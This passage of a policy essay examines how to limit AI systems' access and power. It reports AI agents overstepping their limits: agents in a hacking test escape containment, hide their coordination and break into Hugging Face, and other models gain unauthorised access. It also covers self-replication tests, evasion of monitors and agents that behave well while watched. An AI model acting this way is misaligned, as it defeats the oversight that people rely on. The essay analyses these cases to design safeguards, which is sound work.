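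A sworn statement makes lying risky, but it doesn't prove that every copy is gone. Weights are easy to copy, and the company may have used the deleted model to label data for another one. An order should therefore cover derived models and require records of where the weights went.

Removing one person's data from a model that stays in use is harder to verify. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" a subject, but tests often show that the knowledge was only hidden. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained without medical words needed thirteen times as much retraining to gain medical knowledge as an unlearned model needed to recover it. An inspector could use the same test and treat unusually fast relearning as evidence that the information remains. The test works better for a whole subject than for one person's address, because any model can learn an address from a single example.

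The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the data, or to restore a snapshot saved before the model was trained on it. For a frontier model, that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. European authorities may weigh technical and financial feasibility when they choose a penalty, so the largest models are probably the least likely to face deletion. This is a strong reason to review the data before training. In the biology experiments, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training compute, whereas starting again would use the full amount.

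### An office assistant with three permissions

Once a model is in use, the danger often comes from combining sources of information. For example, a company might give an AI assistant several permissions that are each reasonable on their own: access to mail for drafting replies, to calendars for arranging meetings, and to personnel files for answering questions about leave.

Maria, an employee, has a private appointment every fourth Thursday. Her mail includes a hospital parking receipt, and her personnel file shows that she recently asked how a long absence would affect her pension. Her manager asks an AI assistant, which has permission to read all of these records, who should lead a project that runs until next autumn. The assistant infers from the three facts that Maria may be pregnant or ill, and recommends someone else. It doesn't give its reasons, so neither Maria nor her manager learns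 why she didn't get the job.

A rule on combined access could require the following:

- The employer assesses all the assistant's sources together, and does so again whenever it adds one.
- For each task, the assistant opens only the sources it needs, in the least detailed form that will do.
- It doesn't combine personnel records with mail or calendar entries about the same person unless a named member of staff has approved the purpose.
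- It carries nothing from a personnel file into a later task.

Under this rule, the assistant could see which employees had the right skills and were free for the first meeting, but not Maria's receipts or her pension question. The second requirement applies the long-standing security principle of least privilege, which Roland and colleagues also use to justify their removable parts. The employer should enforce it in the software that controls access, because an instruction to ignore a file is useless if the model reads the file and fails to follow it. The software must also limit what the assistant can observe, since an assistant that watches an employee's screen could see all three sources without opening them.

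Three sources can combine in four ways, but 20 can combine in more than a million, so nobody could write a separate rule for every combination. The employer would have to block combinations of sensitive sources by default and approve exceptions, which would make the assistant slower and less useful. That is acceptable for personnel files, but probably not for every shared document.

The rule can fail if the assistant has memory. If it saves a note that Maria is "unsuitable for long projects", it can use that conclusion next month without opening her file, even if the file has been deleted. The software should label each note with its sources and erase it when the assistant loses access to any of them. Reviewers still need records to find out what went wrong, so the company could keep a separate log for them, which the assistant can't read, and delete it after a fixed period.

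Few proposals set out limits of this kind in detail. Bloomfield and colleagues offer a detailed scheme for biological data, but none of the American bills described earlier appears to restrict what an AI agent may combine or remember. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade AI systems by capability, autonomy, field of use and safety to decide who may use them, but not by the data a system can reach. Under the EU's code of practice, new tools may be a reason to test a model again, but the code does not specify which sources a model should never have access to at the same time.

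The GDPR would cover Maria's case, though she would struggle to prove it. It offers much less protection when the sensitive information isn't about a person. For example, an AI company's coding agent might be able to read the software that monitors it, the security team's list of unfixed flaws and the schedule of who is on duty. Staff could justify each permission separately, but having all three would let the agent work out how and when to avoid being caught. No law described here requires the company to consider the permissions together.

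## Limiting the power an AI system can gather

An AI agent that knows when nobody is watching can do little with that knowledge if it has no passwords, money or computing resources. Power here means whatever an AI system can use to affect the world. The five kinds it can hold are computing resources, money and property, credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other systems), copies of itself, and authority over people or infrastructure.

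An AI system's power depends on what it controls, not only on how intelligent it is. A simple program that controls a dam has far more power of its own than a brilliant model that only answers questions, but a regulator that looks only at test scores will miss the program.

### Who could limit each kind

No single proposal sets a limit for every kind of power. The table combines ideas from AI policy with ordinary practice in banking and computer security.

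| Power | Limit | Measure | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | A ceiling on what the system can rent or start by itself | Chip-hours per day | Cloud providers and data centres |
| Money and property | A spending cap, and nothing held in the system's own name | Dollars per day, across all agents | Banks, payment firms and courts |
| Credentials | Keys that open one system and expire with the task | Number of live keys, and what each one opens | The owner of the system that the key opens |
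| Copies | A maximum number at once, each registered to a person or company | Copies running, including helpers that an agent starts | The company hosting the model |
| Authority | A list of decisions that only a named person may take | Share of the system's recommendations that people change | Employers and the regulators of each industry |

Credentials are probably the easiest to limit, because software can refuse an expired key without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. Computing is also fairly easy to control at large data centres. The identity checks in ControlAI's proposed compute licence would make it harder for an AI system to rent chips there under a false name. Authority is the hardest to limit, because people can hand it over without keeping a record.

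An AI system can also use one kind of power to gain another. Suppose that running a copy of an agent costs $40 a day and each copy earns $50 a day. If the agent spends everything it earns on running more copies, their number grows by a quarter each day, and one copy becomes more than 1,200 in 32 days. Real earnings would fall as the copies competed for the same work. Limiting any one step in this cycle would stop the growth. For example, the hosting company could allow only ten copies, however much money the agent has.

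### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped their containment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had accessed four other publicly available services.

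Axios wrote that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents took over parts of another company's systems to help with a narrow task, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake. A harmless assignment therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent without limits.

OpenAI, which was running the agents, was also slow to notice the attack. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the delay at nearly two weeks. OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July and its discovery to 20 July, which is closer to one week, though the two counts may start from different events. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by the time OpenAI discovered it. If OpenAI's software had counted messages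 between agents that were not supposed to communicate, it could have raised an alarm well before anyone understood what the messages were for.

OpenAI's agents probed US government sites over the summer, according to an Associated Press report in September. One case involved a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Such a portal is open to visitors by design, so checking whether an agent can reach a site isn't enough. The operator has to list the sites where the agent may act and block the rest.

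Other companies have had similar failures. MeriTalk lists three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup. These cases are good evidence that agents can exceed the access they were given, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because most happened while companies were testing how well the models could hack.

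### Why limits must apply to the total

When a system has 1,200 agents, capping each agent's spending can do almost nothing to limit what they spend together. If each agent may spend $100 a day, the group can spend $120,000. A group cap of $5,000 would average about $4 per agent, and the agents could divide the total as the work required.

The same problem affects alarms. Suppose a company investigates any agent that makes more than ten failed login attempts in an hour. If 700 agents make five attempts each, none sets off the alarm, although together they have made 3,500. The company should count attempts per target as well as per agent.

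An AI agent that starts other agents should have to give them part of its own budget and access, so that creating more agents never increases the total. This works within one company, but if 500 companies use the same model and each sets a sensible limit of $5,000 a day, copies of that model can spend $2.5 million a day without any customer being able to see the total. Only the developer, the cloud provider or a large payment firm might notice that thousands of copies had begun buying the same thing. A law could require whichever of them can best observe this activity to report sudden, coordinated changes. The reports could give totals without identifying customers.

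### Can a model copy itself?

The test at OpenAI already ran a large group of agents, so they did not have to copy themselves. A model that escaped alone would need to obtain its weights and money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep running there. The UK AI Security Institute tested these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (2025), with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in 9 groups when the institute used only the hardest versions. Models could rent computing from cloud providers and copy weights out of simple security setups, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

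Counting a model as successful if any of ten attempts works makes it look more capable than it is on a single try. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, its chance on each attempt is only about 7 per cent. But an escaped model might be able to try many times.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put success on its replication tests at about 5 per cent for models from 2023 and over 60 per cent for the best models of 2025. The institute still considered real self-replication unlikely to succeed at that point. One reason for caution about the 60 per cent figure is that a model has to complete every step to replicate. If there are four steps and the model has a 60 per cent chance at each, it completes all four only 13 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent for each step, it succeeds 66 per cent of the time,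 so a modest gain on separate tests could produce a large gain in the real ability.

Those models are now well behind the frontier, so a limit on copies shouldn't depend on models being unable to replicate. But the tests do suggest putting barriers at the steps that were difficult for the models, through identity checks at cloud providers and strong protection for the weights.

### Earning wider permission

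A company may not know how much power an agent can safely hold until it has used the agent for a while. Under staged permission, the agent starts with narrow limits and gets wider ones if it performs well. A hospital's purchasing agent might first draft orders for staff to send. It could then place orders of up to $100 with approved suppliers, and later place larger orders.

The hospital can calculate how long each stage should last. By the same arithmetic as for a model that never succeeds at a test, n independent tasks without a failure put the agent's highest plausible failure rate at about 3/n. If one failure can lose at most L dollars, the highest plausible average loss per task is:

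loss per task = 3 × L / n

Suppose the hospital will accept an average loss of $1 per order, and the agent places 50 orders a day.

| Largest possible loss on one order | Orders needed without a failure | Time at 50 orders a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 300 | 6 days |
| $1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| $10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days |

Each tenfold increase in the limit requires ten times as much evidence. A good record can therefore justify small permissions quickly, but justifying large ones could take years. For those, the hospital would need another protection, such as a person's signature or a delay during which it can cancel the order.

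The formula also assumes that an agent that behaves well with $100 will behave equally well with $10,000. Companies face the same problem with a new employee, but they can expect the employee to remain the same person. A developer can replace a model overnight, so a record should apply only to a particular version with particular tools. A thousand copies could complete 30,000 orders in a day, but this would be much weaker evidence than 600 days of work, because every copy has the same faults and has met only one day's conditions. And if an agent could recognise that good behaviour now would bring more freedom later, its record would be weak evidence of how it would use that freedom.

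### The tiers of the accessibility model

Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation make a system's safety record part of a wider scheme, the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) of September 2026. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited abilities | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
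| 2: AI for Exploration | Research, development and business use below the frontier | Registered users, with checks that tighten as ability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Approved organisations, with full records of use | Not available for download |

An independent body would grade each system on capability, autonomy, field of use, and usage and safety. The highest grade would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't move a powerful agent into Tier 1 by describing it as a teaching tool. If a system hadn't passed its safety tests, or had safeguards that users could remove, the body could restrict access within the tier or move the system up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

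The autonomy scale comes closest to limiting an AI system's power. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools with a person's confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for extended periods with authority to take external actions, and a level 4 system can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its other scores are lower.

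But the tiers mainly determine who may use a system, and they don't cap a level 4 agent's spending or the number of copies. An approved bank or electricity company could give such an agent a great deal of power, and Toh and Jain list finance and critical infrastructure among the settings for Tier 3. The scheme relies on a separate upper limit on capability and autonomy from another paper by the same foundation.

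The evidence for the tiers is thin. Toh and Jain ran no experiments, and they call the curves in one of their main diagrams illustrative. In one study they cite, researchers with the weights of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 spent less than $200 removing its safety training. This result is a good reason to keep the weights of dangerous models private, but it doesn't show that three tiers work better than two or five, or that a good record at level 2 predicts safe behaviour at level 3.

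Researchers could test the second claim by giving several agents wider permissions in a simulated company and comparing their failures with their earlier records. If the earlier records didn't predict the failures, regulators should rely on fixed limits instead. Toh and Jain accept that the science of evaluation is young and that their scheme would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands.

### No property and no seat on the board

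Some US states limit AI power by denying AI systems legal personhood. A legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops government bodies from granting or recognising it. Ohio's more detailed House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers, and would leave people and companies responsible for the harm their systems cause.

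These rules are easy to test because land and company registers list names. They also leave someone to sue. If an AI system could own a company, its developer might argue that the company alone should pay for any damage, even if the company had no money left.

Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood limit what a system can own much more than what it can do. An agent with a company's bank card owns nothing but can still spend the company's money, and a human director can sign every document that an AI system drafts. These laws work best when they support other limits. For example, a spending cap is easier to enforce when every account belongs to someone under a court's jurisdiction.

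### Forbidding agents that nobody can test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a more direct restriction on long-term planning agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. These agents choose plans by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent might learn that the best way to secure its goal is to gain resources and prevent people from interfering. If developers train it to maximise a reward, the most reliable way to get the reward may be to take control of whatever supplies it.

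Cohen and colleagues argue that tests can't settle whether a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent may have to give it a real chance to do harm. They would therefore forbid developers from building such agents that are capable enough to be dangerous, and would control the resources needed to build them.

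This avoids waiting for a failed test, and it restricts one way of building AI instead of all advanced AI. A model that scores well in chemistry but doesn't plan far ahead would remain legal. A regulator would still need to decide what counts as a "long" period. Companies now train agents on tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so a strict definition could cover much of the industry. The July attack gives the argument some support because the agents broke rules in pursuit of a test objective, but they did so within days, and OpenAI eventually found out. The attack doesn't establish that testing more capable agents is impossible.

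ControlAI's list of prohibited abilities overlaps with this proposal. It would ban superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and "unbounded" systems, meaning those whose dangerous abilities a developer can't show to be under control. The brief states this last rule backwards, allowing development only if a robust safety case "cannot be made". The intention is clear, but a statute with that wording would ban the systems with the best evidence of safety.

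ControlAI's rule on breakout is unusual because it could let a regulator stop an AI system from accessing outside networks even when a customer had authorised the access, if the regulator considered it unsafe by design. That would cover a company that carelessly gave an agent access to its whole network. ControlAI also says the regulator should prohibit unauthorised replication, but its more detailed list of bans has no separate entry for this.

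### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the furthest-reaching American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of fields. When they introduced the bill, the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equals people would no longer qualify on that ground. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

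The bill has three main parts:

| Part | What it covers | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Superintelligence, and systems with any listed "precursor" trait | Permanently |
| Pause | Development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Charters and approval | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | After the pause |

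*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the pause and the charters. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The new department would monitor systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

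The precursor traits matter most for limiting power. Roll Call names helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. The last two are ways for a system to gain or keep power, so they could be useful grounds for a halt even without an agreed definition of superintelligence.

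The start of the pause is clearer than its end. A developer can calculate whether a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, but it can't know when a department that doesn't exist will be fully staffed. A president or Congress that disliked the department could keep it understaffed, and the pause would then continue indefinitely unless Congress changed the law.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. The two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee in November (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). They will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the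 new Congress, and he renewed his call for the full ban on 30 November in reply to Amodei's essay, as Common Dreams reported. Lawmakers in Britain also have a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### Can anyone test for a forbidden system?

Critics of the bill focus on its definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the text covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six listed traits. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors claim in their announcement that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the permanent ban would apply to existing models, regardless of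 what happened to the temporary pause.

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, usually opposes new regulation, but this objection is sound. It matters more because, according to *Reason*, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher shouldn't face prison over a word that nobody can apply consistently. The phrase "deceive humans" has the same fault, since a chatbot that bluffs in a card game arguably deceives its human opponents.

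The main definition is no easier to apply. Suppose a regulator tests a model in 100 fields and it beats people in 60, which is most of them. If the regulator adds 30 fields in which people still do better, the share falls to 46 per cent and the model becomes legal, though its abilities haven't changed. The regulator would also have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert.

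Supporters could answer that Congress often writes a general standard and lets an agency fill in the details. The department could publish the fields, the tests and the pass marks, and update them as evidence improved. That would fix much of the problem, but the criminal penalties should apply only after the tests were public. For the most worrying traits, a law could also forbid acts instead of abilities. It is much easier for inspectors to check whether a company let an agent rent computing without a named person's approval than to prove that the agent "could lead to" superintelligence. Such a rule would do less about a model that became dangerous before gaining any resources, so it couldn't fully replace a capability threshold.

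Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to the ban being permanent and unilateral. He would accept a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, and supports a federal AI agency. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safety rules, also declined to endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach. This suggests that some people who take the danger seriously also have doubts about the bill.

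### The cost of limits, and power that nobody recorded

Limits also make agents less useful. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals take nearly seven hours, and the company might as well have given the work to that person. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every action, but a company can let the agent take small, reversible actions freely and require approval only for the rest. If one action in 20 needs approval, the approvals take 20 minutes a day. That time is easier to justify because it is spent on the actions that could do the most damage.

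Power that people give an AI system informally is harder to control. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to recommend which patients to see first. The rules leave the decision to a nurse, but she has 300 recommendations to check and the system is usually right, so she starts approving them all. The system now has authority over the patients' care, although no document grants it and controls such as spending caps and expiring passwords would not detect it.

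The clinic could measure this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations in a safe exercise. If the nurse corrects only 4 of 20, her approval is a weak safeguard, and the clinic should treat the system as if it made the decisions. The clinic could then give her fewer cases and more time, or restrict the system to patients whose order matters less. Such an exercise wouldn't work as well for a chief executive who asks an AI system for private advice and follows it, because nobody else may know the system was involved. A law can hold the executive responsible for the decision, but it can't easily limit how much influence the advice has.

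## Competition between companies and between countries

A company that limits what its AI agents can do or waits for a review bears the cost immediately. If a rival does neither, the careful company may lose customers without making anyone safer. Governments worry about rival countries for the same reason.

### Two companies at a checkpoint

Suppose companies A and B each reach a checkpoint with a model they can't show is safe. Each can either continue or pause until it has evidence of safety. The first number for each outcome is its value to A and the second is its value to B, counting profit and each company's share of the danger.

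| | B stops | B goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A goes on** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if both stopped (6 each) than if both went on (4 each). But A does better by going on whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B stops, and 4 instead of 1 if B goes on. The same is true of B, so both go on and get 4 each.

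Competition can push AI companies to move too fast even if none of them is reckless. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an industry in which each company can slow itself but not the others, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. Evan Hubinger still leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's computing agreements over the 11 months to August 2026 may be worth up to $517 billion, by one estimate, and many run for years.

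The result depends on the numbers in the table. If the danger of going on alone reduced its value to only 5, each company would stop as long as it trusted the other to stop. A company that thinks the danger is small would prefer that both went on. Companies do sometimes stop alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but those stops lasted days or weeks, which may set a leading company back only a little. The table better describes a stop long enough for a rival to take the lead.

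A penalty can change A's choice if the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is large enough. If it exceeds 2, A does better by stopping when B stops. If it exceeds 3, A does better by stopping even when B goes on. A fine of 10 changes nothing if the regulator catches one violation in ten. If the regulator catches one in four, the fine works only when each company trusts the other to stop. If it catches four in ten, the fine works without that trust.

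Verification can help enforce a pause even without fines, because a company that catches its rival cheating can resume development. Suppose companies A and B agree to a six-month pause. A's payoff is 6 a month while both pause, 8 while it cheats undetected, and 4 once B finds out and resumes. A gets 36 in total if both keep the pause. If A cheats from the start, it gets 32 if B finds out after two months and 40 if B takes four. With these payoffs, A gains by cheating whenever detection takes more than half the remaining time, so a pause with a fixed end date deters cheating least near its end.

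A government can also close its market to models that skipped the checkpoint. In this example, A would have to lose more than 25 per cent of the value of continuing before it preferred to stop alongside B, and more than 75 per cent before it would stop whatever B did. The second figure is probably too high, because a company that stopped would gain some of the customers its rival lost. A developer will comply if it does most of its business in that market, but not if it does only a tenth of its business there or wants the model for its own research.

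### The same table for countries

No court can fine the United States or China for skipping a checkpoint. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A small gap makes cooperation harder because each side hopes to gain more by continuing alone.

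Governments also have a reason to care about checkpoints abroad, because they can be harmed by a model that they neither built nor had any chance to review. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals.

Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and addressed companies and countries together, proposing embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Employees of AI companies had already called for a slowdown in July in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In response to the essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

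Only the first of Amodei's three proposals has produced much so far. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which avoids the problem in the table because it doesn't require either company to slow down. The leading companies don't appear to have made any binding agreement on pace. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei himself wrote that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

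### How much time a national checkpoint can buy

Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models sets a rough limit on what an American checkpoint can achieve. Suppose a Chinese developer would match a new American ability L months after an American company first built it. If the American company holds its model back, the Chinese developer has less to copy, so each month of the hold delays it by some fraction c of a month. The longest hold that still delays the ability's public arrival is:

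longest useful hold = L / (1 − c)

| Delay to the Chinese developer per month of hold | L = 6 months | L = 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of a month | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half a month | 12 months | 24 months |

A checkpoint in one country can delay the spread of an ability only until the public can get it from a Chinese model. A 30- or 60-day review would end well before then, so it would delay the spread by its full length. The checkpoint could not keep the ability out of circulation for many years.

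A delay of months is still useful to people who can use the time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. Amodei estimated that a Chinese model with similar hacking ability would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027, so defenders should have tried to finish their most urgent repairs before October.

Amodei's figure is one executive's estimate, and his company competes with the developers he was describing. Any estimate based on released models would also understate the American lead, because companies keep some models unreleased. TechCentral describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as closing in on the frontier but does not quantify the gap.

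Chinese progress in AI matters more for the spread of dangerous abilities because some Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released the company's latest model as open source. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Do checkpoints hand the lead to China?

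The argument against American checkpoints is that China will build the same systems anyway, so American companies would lose time for nothing. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The strength of the competition argument against checkpoints depends on what the checkpoint stops. If officials review only public releases, the company can keep training its next model and using the current one for research, so a month's hold reduces its sales but takes away little of its technical lead. A long halt to training or internal use shrinks that lead much more. Opponents of all checkpoints therefore often have a good case against long pauses but a much weaker one against short reviews before release.

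One reply is to apply the rules to foreign models too, as Hassabis's standards body eventually would. This would protect American companies at home from less careful foreign rivals, but it would do little about a Chinese developer that sells mainly in China, or about weights that anyone can download.

Another reply relies on restricting China's access to chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the rule works, Chinese developers will take longer to catch up, and the United States will lose less of its lead when a checkpoint delays its own developers.

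But chip controls become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under approved licences, because China is developing its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If he and Amodei are both right, Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Better methods, foreign chips and copying from the leaders could all help explain this gap, and export controls affect only some of these.

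The current controls also give China no reason to adopt checkpoints, because they depend on who the buyer is, not on how carefully the buyer develops AI. A Chinese company with excellent safeguards faces the same restrictions as a careless one.

The last reply is that China has reasons of its own to regulate. It already has rules on generative AI, and Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law, like the EU's, tied extra scrutiny to training compute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further, recommending that for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the option to shut a system down. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which suggests that some people in the Chinese industry take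 checkpoints seriously. But the report doesn't represent any government or company and excludes military AI, so it isn't evidence that Beijing would stop a leading Chinese model.

### Inspectors, treaties and agreed danger levels

Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. The AI agency would write common safety standards, check that members follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. The benefits would give countries that don't build frontier models a reason to join.

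The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first agree on how to test models, and governments would then turn those methods into shared standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the policies they promised, and inspections of data centres would come later. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member countries.

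Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons say that countries agreed those weapons were dangerous but do not agree that AI is. Belfield hopes that independent tests will settle the disagreement. That seems optimistic, because governments can interpret the same test result differently, especially if one of them would have to give up a lead. Critics also point out that software is much easier to move than uranium. Belfield answers that training the software takes enormous, visible machinery.

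A different proposal, from Trager and colleagues, would have an international body certify each country's regulations and leave inspections to that country, much as international aviation standards work. This is less intrusive and probably easier to accept, but the United States, home to most of the leading companies, currently has no compulsory federal review to certify.

Belfield proposes a treaty on chips to support the agency. Only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. Members would give each chip a unique identity, record its owners and carry out random audits. Chips suit this purpose because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods under international export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

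Unlike the present export controls, the treaty would reward a country for adopting checkpoints. But the offer is most attractive while China still needs foreign chips, and negotiating and building such a system could take years. The threat of losing imports would also put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design many of the best chips.

Countries could agree now on restrictions that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of danger. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments planned to identify the levels at which risks would become severe without safeguards. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move by a set amount, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic. A government that doubts the danger would expect to give up little by signing such an agreement, because it thinks the restrictions will never take effect.

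Countries would be most tempted to cheat when the agreement took effect, because the first to reach the danger level would gain the most by denying it. Imprecise capability measurements would make this easier to deny. METR's three estimates of the length of tasks that one OpenAI model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Inspectors would need access well before a country reached the threshold, and the agreement should also cover events that are easier to establish, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's systems without instructions.

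### What inspectors can and can't check

| Claim | How to check it | What could escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "These are all our large data centres" | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Smaller sites, or work spread across many of them |
| "We own this many chips" | A register of chips and random inspections | Smuggled or domestically made chips that nobody registered |
| "We declared every large training run" | Usage records and challenges to random chips | Runs on unregistered chips, or training disguised as other work |
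| "Our model is below the danger level" | Independent tests | Hidden abilities, or a different model from the one in use |
| "We have stopped research on more capable models" | Interviews and records, with no reliable method yet | New ideas, small experiments and private use of AI |

Large facilities are the easiest to find. Belfield expects that by 2030, a frontier training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

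Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company claims that a data centre is idle but secretly uses 5 per cent of its chips. If inspectors challenge 60 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in use. If the company uses only 1 per cent, they need about 300 challenges for the same chance. These numbers are nearly the same for any large data centre.

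Random checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 44,000 Nvidia A100 chips 12 weeks at full speed. A hidden site with 11,000 of them would need 48 weeks. Hiding a run on a smaller site makes it slower, but better training methods reduce the delay. Belfield accepts that the approach would be much less useful if training no longer depended on large concentrations of computing power.

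Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. AI would be harder to inspect, because inspectors can count missiles and watch workers destroy them but can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model. They would also see valuable secrets, so Belfield wants pilot projects to find ways of checking compliance without spreading them. For now, countries could verify a treaty limit on large training runs with some confidence, but not a general promise to stop improving AI.

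### The US–China dialogue

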